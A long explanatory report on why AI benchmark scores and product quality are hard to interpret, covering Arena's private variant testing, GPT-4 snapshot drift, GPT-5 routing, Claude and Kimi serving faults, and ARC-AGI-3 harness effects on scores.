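Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond Meta. Arena let developers test unreleased variants under code names, see the scores privately, and choose which one to release. Only the released model's score then appeared on the leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, as the paper discloses.

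The team combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Those records leave out private tests, so the team looked for these by running 5,864 battles of its own from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the scores. The team attributed 27 code-named variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta's 27 were all from the month before Llama 4's release, and a separate leaderboard for image tasks had 16 more from Meta.

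Asking models who they are is an imperfect way to identify them. Some of Arena's experimental entries replied that they were ChatGPT, and the team had to reassign them by their code names. A larger limitation is that Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had 27 variants to choose from but not how much it gained by choosing among them.

Arena denied favouring anyone. It cited a public policy on unreleased models dating from March 2024 and said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025. Arena also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which supports the complaint that the existing policy did not say this.

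Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received most of the data. OpenAI's models accounted for an estimated 20.4% of it and Google's for 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena had also effectively withdrawn 205 of the 243 models from battles but officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that open models had 40.9% of battles, not the roughly 9% that Singh and colleagues reported. This last disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the study's own figure to 38.6%.

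Access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, the copies beat a similar-sized Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but that figure describes ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style requests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on Arena data helps with such requests, but weaker evidence of how far it would raise a model on the leaderboard.

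### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants that are all equally good, with true score $R$. As in classical test theory, each variant's measured score is $R + e_k$, where the random error $e_k$ depends on which visitors and requests it happened to get. The developer publishes the highest score, so the expected result is

$$E[\text{published score}] = R + E[\max(e_1, \dots, e_N)]$$

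To see why the last term is positive, suppose each error is independently +10 or −10 points, with equal probability. The best of $N$ scores is too low only if all $N$ are, which has probability $(1/2)^N$. The average error of the best score is $10(1 - 2^{1-N})$, which is zero for one variant, 5 points for two, and 7.5 for three. Real errors are closer to a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so the inflation keeps growing with $N$, but more and more slowly. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected inflation is about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 variants, $2\sigma$ for 27, and $2.25\sigma$ for 50.

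The value of $\sigma$ falls as the number of votes grows. For a model that plays $n$ battles against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, the formula for winning chances gives $\sigma \approx 347/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows the resulting inflation in points.

| Votes per variant | 2 variants | 10 variants | 27 variants | 50 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
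| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Take 27 identical variants with a true score of 1300 and 1,000 votes each. The best of them should score about 1322, which implies that it would win 53% of its battles against an opponent at 1300, when the true figure is 50%. That is a small difference in quality, but it can be worth several places on a crowded leaderboard. (The 27 matches Meta's count, but the 22 points are not an estimate of Meta's gain, since its variants were probably not identical.)

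Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't address the objection that a developer can benefit from this noise by publishing only the higher score.

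Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that a simulation in the study drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and confused true differences between variants with random error. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The revised study reports its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Random error alone would produce gains that large only if each variant had received fewer than 200 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from true differences between variants.

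When the variants' true scores differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant again gets 1,000 votes. The winner's published score will be about 46 points above the average variant's true score. About 35 of those points will be a real advantage with voters, and the other 11 will be inflation, compared with 22 when the variants don't differ.

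Re-testing the chosen variant also reduces the inflation. If the winner of the identical variants gets 2,000 fresh votes and Arena pools them with the original 1,000, about 7 of the 22 points remain. If Arena counts only the fresh votes, the expected inflation is zero.

Random error is too small to explain the gap between the two Mavericks. In another of the Cohere tests, two different variants of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. At that spacing, the thirty places between the Mavericks would be more than 100 points. Voters probably did like the experimental Maverick much more than the released one. More votes for it would not have corrected the ranking, because it was the wrong model to rank.

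### An upper limit or a product

Picking the best variant makes sense when the goal is to learn what the best available system can do, and METR advises testing the highest-performing version. Arena defends private testing on similar grounds, saying that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair if the developer then releases the winning model. For the winner's score to be informative as an upper limit, the developer should also say how many variants it tried, score the winner again on new votes, and say whether anyone else can use it.

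As an upper limit, the score of 1417 showed that Meta could tune a version of Maverick to please Arena's voters almost as much as the leading model did. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a newsletter article on the launch, treats the result as a sign of the growing power of open weights, even though the ranked version was not the one released. For that conclusion to hold, someone would have to tune the downloadable weights to the same level, and Meta's spokesperson left such customisation to developers. The score was wrong as a description of what people would get by downloading Maverick.

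### The policy in 2026

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy of 30 April, now allows a model on the leaderboard before its general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical and publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one. Under these rules, Arena would have had to remove the experimental Maverick.

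The April policy left a smaller gap. Developers could choose a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the visitor's request) for the test, so a customer who used the same model without that prompt would have had a different system. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes this permission. Neither version covers changes a company makes to its service long after release.

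The rules on selection have changed less. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 a model that was tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to tag only models from developers that tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until they had 2,000 fresh votes. The tag now applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested, but Arena no longer states in its policy how many votes are enough.

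Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of private variants tested at once, perhaps at three. The current policy does neither. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and they don't have to disclose how many they tried. A reader who sees a preliminary score therefore can't tell which column of the table above applies to it.

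## One product name, changing systems: GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude

Llama 4 Maverick had two versions at the same time. Often, though, versions come one after another, because a company keeps a product's name while replacing the model, instructions or servers behind it.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 by sending both the same requests through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal. On a set of programming problems, the share of answers that worked without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who already believed that GPT-4 had got worse took these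 figures as confirmation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores zero, though neither can recognise a prime. They therefore ran a second test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that none had an easy divisor. The March snapshot called nearly all of them prime, and the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite. On this evidence, the two snapshots were equally bad at the task but had different default guesses. The March snapshot's written working supports this. For 19997, it listed every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor, then stated that none of them was one, without doing any division.

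Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Their published breakdown gives these results for GPT-4:

| Correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 random composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A score of 84.0% takes very little skill on this test, so the fall to 51.1% is weaker evidence of a lost skill than it looks. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. (Only about 5% of the composites are as hard as the ones Narayanan and Kapoor chose.) The score is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 could do more than check last digits. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on them either, and Chen and colleagues judged its reasoning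 mostly sound in eight answers they read by hand.

Their revised paper has a better test, which Narayanan and Kapoor's reply does not cover because it came out before the revision. GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and the March score is much harder to explain as a constant guess on this test. The prompt told the model to think step by step. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the later snapshot was no worse when both answered directly. With it, the March snapshot wrote about 2,160 characters per answer and the June snapshot wrote 10, so the June snapshot had largely stopped responding to the instruction.

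The drop in programming scores had a simpler cause. The June snapshot put three backticks before and after its code, a convention that makes chat windows display code in a separate box. The automatic test treated the backticks as part of the program, so the answers failed. When Chen and colleagues removed everything but the code, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% in the earlier snapshot to 70% in June. The original complaint was still partly fair, because the prompt had asked for only code, and software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have broken in June.

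### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the results to how companies train chatbots. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a months-long process that nobody repeats for an existing model. Companies then regularly adjust its behaviour with fine-tuning, which is cheaper. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it, so one would expect a model's behaviour to change from month to month while its capabilities stay about the same.

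They are right that the 2023 study contains no good evidence of lost capability. Their more general expectation is less certain, because fine-tuning could also damage a capability, and developers now do far more training after pre-training than they did in 2023. Showing that a capability has survived requires eliciting it again. Removing the backticks did this for programming. For happy numbers, the study did not test other wordings that might have made the June snapshot write out its working, so the capability may have survived, but this was not demonstrated. In lecture slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that eliciting the capability took slightly different prompts.

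The distinction does little to help users, as both of them acknowledge. If the furniture shop's software expects a bare refund amount and the new snapshot puts it in a sentence, the refunds stop, regardless of what the model can still do. The shop's product has failed, but a critic who cites that failure as a limit of GPT-4 is mistaken.

### GPT-5's router

Chen and colleagues could name the two snapshots they compared, but users who tried GPT-5 in ChatGPT on its first day, 7 August 2025, often couldn't tell which model had answered them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of both models took over once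 a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* adds that Pro subscribers could also use a version that reasoned for longer.

On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been broken for part of the previous day and that, as a result, "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). His full statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, also announced changes to how the router chose a model and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Altman did not say how many requests the fault affected or where they went, though his description suggests that hard questions went to the fast model.

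An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the fast model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and the reasoning model 90%. If the router sends a share $r$ of them to the reasoning model at random, the expected score is

$$60\% + 30\% \times r$$

With half of the questions going to each model, "GPT-5" scores 75%. If the router fails and every question goes to the fast model, it scores 60%, even though neither model has changed. A good router should raise the score above what the formula gives by sending the hard questions to the stronger model, so its failure would lower the score by more than 15 points.

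Users' first verdicts varied accordingly. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes one user who found GPT-5 without reasoning about as good as GPT-4o or slightly worse, but thought GPT-5 with reasoning was an improvement on o3. Another user no longer knew what "GPT-5" referred to. These users chose their own questions, so their impressions can't establish how good either model was. But they show that readers need the date, subscription plan and mode to interpret a verdict on "GPT-5" from that week, much as they need the version when a paper says only "ChatGPT". Even with those details, the result may be hard to reproduce, because OpenAI continuously trains the router on users' behaviour.

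### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

A service can also get worse even when its model and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced many complaints about Claude to three faults in how Anthropic ran the model in August and early September.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
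| A wrong setting on one type of chip sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| A shortcut for finding the likeliest next tokens sometimes missed the likeliest one | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

An earlier workaround had hidden the fault in the bottom row. Claude generates text one token at a time, and the software picks each token from a list of probable ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished from the list, because different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. They added a workaround, then removed it in August when they fixed the precision problem, which exposed this second bug. It appeared only with certain models and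 certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The shares for Sonnet 4 also understate how much some users were affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so bad answers came in clusters. The share of misrouted requests varied by provider, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer of Google and a customer of Anthropic could therefore have tested "Claude Sonnet 4" in the same hour and reached different conclusions about it.

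Anthropic's own tests missed the faults. The company says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, that the evaluations were too noisy, and that privacy rules kept engineers from reading the conversations in which users had encountered the problem. The small share of affected requests would have made detection hard anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests scored 30 points lower than the rest. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average would fall by 0.24 points. On a test where the model normally scores 80%, an evaluator would need more than 200,000 questions in each of two runs to distinguish that fall from chance. In the hour when 16% of requests were affected, the average would fall by 4.8 points and about 560 questions per run would be enough, but the evaluator would have to test the live service during that hour.

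Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of high demand. Outsiders cannot easily check this or the rest of its account of its servers.

### Later complaints about coding assistants

OpenAI's engineers found no large fault when they investigated complaints that Codex, the company's coding assistant, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team reran evaluations on each type of hardware and on successive versions of the software. Codex performed slightly worse on some older machines, and a bug that made it switch languages in mid-sentence affected under 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell each time Codex had to summarise a long session to free up memory, and more sessions were reaching that point. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex, so some may have been comparing a complicated setup with their earlier, simpler one.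 As with GPT-4 in 2023, people may also have noticed more of the product's limits as they used it more. Complaints are therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, though they are a good reason to look for a fault.

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had better grounds. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April, attributes them to three changes in the product, none of which touched the model or the API:

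- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug into sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but went on deleting it at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
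- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task required more, and the text between its actions to 25. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after one evaluation had shown a 3% drop.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower default is consistent with that statement only if "model" excludes the settings, since the company knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results. It explained the change in a notice inside the product, and users could turn the effort back up, but most kept the default. Medium effort was therefore the representative setting for claims about what most Claude Code users had in March 2026, but the wrong one for claims about the model's upper limit.

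Pre-release tests missed all three problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff used different builds from the public and that the evaluations for the length limit were too narrow. It also quotes a commenter's fair objection that Anthropic changed the standing instructions after publishing benchmark results that used the old ones.

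One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her own session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ says that the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her report. Her records cover real work rather than a fixed set of tasks, so changes in the work could explain part of the shift.

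### The same weights on different hosts

With an open-weight model, many companies can run the same weights and sell access under the same model name. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, received complaints that Kimi K2 was unreliable at calling tools. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* therefore sends 4,000 fixed requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures the share of tool calls that follow the required format, and how far the host and the official API agree on when to call a tool. The measure of agreement is

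$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{requests on which both call a tool}}{\text{calls by the host} + \text{calls by the official API}}$$

The table gives some of the results for the Kimi K2 Thinking model on 15 November 2025. (vLLM is free software for running models, not a company selling access.)

| Where the model ran | Tool calls | Correct format | Agreement ($F_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% | Reference |
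| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | At least 73% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 87.2% | At least 73% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | At least 73% |
| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 96.5% | 72.2% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.0% | 68.1% |

The agreement scores need a baseline because the model's choices are partly random. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own API, the average agreement was only 76%, so it accepts anything above 73%. NovitaAI's 72.2% misses that threshold by less than a point, which is hardly a failure. Chutes is more clearly different, because it called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice as often as the official API. With that many calls, its agreement could not have exceeded 70%.

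Format errors matter more in long tasks. If 84.6% of calls are valid, errors are independent and the harness never retries, only 19% of ten-call tasks will avoid a format error. Someone who tested Kimi through such a host could easily conclude that the model can't do multi-step work.

Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in showing that other hosts are worse, and it uses its own service as the standard. The results are more credible because several competitors scored 100% on format and anyone can repeat the check with the half of the test set that Moonshot has published. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* makes the same comparison in another testing toolkit. But the ranking of hosts does not carry over from one model to another. DeepInfra got 86.9% of its calls right with Kimi K2 Thinking and 100% with another version of Kimi K2, tested on the same day.

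Some of the gap came from the software around the weights. Moonshot's API renames earlier tool calls into the form Kimi expects before the model sees them, a step that other hosts had to add. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* attributes the problem to outdated chat templates, which convert a conversation into the text format a model was trained on. It recommends versions of Kimi with corrected templates. The November results therefore describe how those hosts ran Kimi at the time, and may no longer hold.

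Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many odd benchmark scores came from users choosing the wrong sampling settings. After ruling those out, the company still found widespread differences between hosts. It introduced a broader check alongside the Kimi K2.6 model, with long mathematics problems included because long answers can reveal memory faults and excessive compression that short tests miss. The full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is feasible for a host but not for a customer such as a furniture shop.

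### Telling the causes apart

Suppose the shop's assistant got 180 of its 200 past refund requests right in March and gets 160 right in June. The easiest check is to score the stored March answers again with the June grader. If they now score 160 too, the grading has changed, and the assistant may be no worse than before. Stored answers also let other people find faults in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could quote GPT-4's empty working on 19997 because Chen and colleagues had released their data.

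If the grading is sound, the shop needs to know whether a fall of 20 could be chance. What matters is how many individual requests changed in each direction. Let $b$ be the number that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. If nothing has changed, the two should be about equal, and

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

should rarely exceed 2. With $b = 30$ and $c = 10$, it is about 3.2, which is hard to put down to luck. Repeating the requests on a single day gives another baseline. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June snapshots, whereas running either snapshot twice changed only 2.8% or 7.0% of them.

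Next the shop can rerun the March snapshot in its current setup, if the snapshot is still available. In 2023, OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months. If the old snapshot still gets 180, the new model (or its fit with the shop's instructions) explains the fall. If it also drops to 160, the cause is something the two runs share, such as the harness, the order database or the host's servers. A fixed snapshot rules out a change of model but not a fault in how the host runs it, as users of Sonnet 4 discovered in August 2025.

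Evaluators can separate the remaining causes by sending the same requests to the same snapshot through another host or through the maker's own API. In August 2025, this would have shown Sonnet 4 doing worse through Anthropic than through Google. In April 2026, it would have shown the API working normally while Claude Code did worse, suggesting that the cause was in the product around the model.

All these checks depend on reference tasks that resemble real use. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so 200 refund requests sent one after another would never have triggered it. The shop would need some test conversations in which the customer returns after at least an hour away.

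## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

Like the Claude Code bug of March 2026, the official test software for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, deletes the model's earlier reasoning. The software does this by design after every move. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that software and 99.9% in a harness that kept its reasoning.

### The games and the scoring

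The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move, or selects a cell. The player, a person or an AI system, has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply this to a series of harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so general knowledge helps little. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" (ARC Prize tests companies' models on them but does not publish them), and 55 are for a competition.

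The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, which is about the median number of actions among people who completed it, and let $a_l$ be the number that the AI system took. The score for a completed level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, or run code if the harness allows it, without lowering its score.

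A game's score is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. A system completes the first level in 20 actions and the next two in 40 each, then gets stuck. Its score is

$$\frac{1 \times 100\% + 2 \times 25\% + 3 \times 25\%}{1+2+3+4+5} = 15\%$$

even though it completed three levels out of five. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a system with 7.8% did not necessarily win 7.8% of them.

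ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. But OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Why the official harness is minimal

ARC Prize wants to measure how a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. A programmer who has seen the games can write strategies for them into a harness, and the score then partly measures the programmer's intelligence. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same bare interface and short prompt, with no tools, and it excludes scores from the public games.

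The paper supports this choice with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on games the designers of a harness have seen does not carry over to new ones. The example doesn't quite support this, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked from. It shows that the harness helped on one new game but not on another.

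The Duke harness also pointed to a problem with the official one. The Duke harness let the model search its record of past moves by writing Python code, since the full record of frames would quickly fill the model's input. As the paper acknowledges, the 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and reply in the required format. Its score of zero with the official harness therefore had some other cause.

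ARC Prize at first looked for the cause of the low scores mainly in the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had official scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often saw what a single action did but failed to infer a general rule from it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger, and sometimes completed a level without learning how it worked.

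The analysis describes GPT-5.5 as proposing one theory after another without committing to any. A model that has to work out the game afresh on every move would probably do this, so the harness may have been partly responsible. The harness is less likely to explain the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it. In one game, it passed the first level by luck and kept the same wrong theory in the second.

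By July, the best official score was 7.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" for a model with such strong results in mathematics. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

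The same contrast puzzled OpenAI, whose engineers looked at how Sol had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) identifies two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, keeping only its past moves and the brief notes attached to them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

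OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings used in ChatGPT and Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning in the conversation from one turn to the next, and *compaction* summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

To see why retained reasoning should help, suppose that on its tenth move a model works out that a certain key rotates a block and that the block has to match a target, then replies with only the name of the key. If its reasoning is discarded, it can see on the next turn that it pressed the key, but not why. It has to infer the rule again from the record, which takes more tokens and may lead it to a different theory. With its reasoning retained, it can continue with its plan. OpenAI observed that Sol spent less time thinking before each action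 and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained.

A model could have preserved its theory by writing it into its reply, since the official prompt stated that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". But the prompt also asked for the exact action to take, and it did not mention that private reasoning would be lost. OpenAI trains its models to think in private and to rely on having those thoughts later, which would naturally lead them to write brief replies.

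Compaction matters in longer games. If each cell of the grid takes one character, a frame takes 4,096, and 175,000 characters hold about 42 frames. One late level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so even a model that played as well as a person would lose the frames from its first moves before finishing. It would already have lost what it learned on earlier levels, unless its notes mentioned it. A summary can preserve a rule in one sentence after the frames that revealed it have been dropped, but it can also omit something important or preserve a mistake.

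The two headline scores don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI changed both settings at once. Separating their effects requires varying one setting at a time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) crosses four agent set-ups with two OpenAI models and two levels of reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result and ran the test itself. It also used the public games, which makes its scores hard to compare with official ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private games in the official harness. Under those conditions, Sol had scored 7.8%, compared with 13.3% on the public games. If the two settings raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public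 score, it would get about 22%, which is less than Opus 5 got without them.

Even that estimate is shaky, because ARC Prize's April paper says the public games are easier, but its testing policy now says they are harder than the semi-private ones.

The two settings do not explain all of Sol's failures. Even with both on, Sol scored about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

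### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the minimal *Standard* harness, a model keeps only the notes it puts in its visible replies. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the provider's features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last column is the difference between the two scores.

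| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
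| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the choice of harness changes the score by between 36 and 81 points. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's explanation of Sol's failures would account for this. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to solve much of the puzzle again each time, and more effort makes it more likely to succeed. A model that keeps its reasoning needs to discover each rule only once. But scores in the Provider Adapter harness are also so close to 100% that more effort could barely raise them. On harder games, effort might matter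 there too.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model with private reasoning switched off writes out its reasoning in its replies, which the harness preserves, while at low effort it reasons briefly in private and that reasoning is then lost. ARC Prize does not explain the difference, but it publishes replays, so someone could check whether the replies were longer with reasoning off.

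Chance could also explain the gap between "none" and "low", because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, but it would take a lot of bad luck. One semi-private game is worth 1.8 points, so the gap amounts to almost ten whole games. In the Provider Adapter column, all six scores lie within two games of each other, so their order means little. Choosing the best of six runs inflates a score, as it did on Arena, but the effect here is small because the six average 98.3%.

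Astra's higher-scoring runs also cost less. A model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns, and the provider charges for the text that the model reads and writes on every turn. ARC Prize found that, across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. An evaluator who chooses a basic harness to save money may therefore pay more for a worse result. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so either ARC Prize made an exception or the policy is out of date.

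At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. Many readers would have agreed six months earlier, when no frontier model had reached 1% in the official test.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people have to learn. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

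### Comparing Astra with its predecessor

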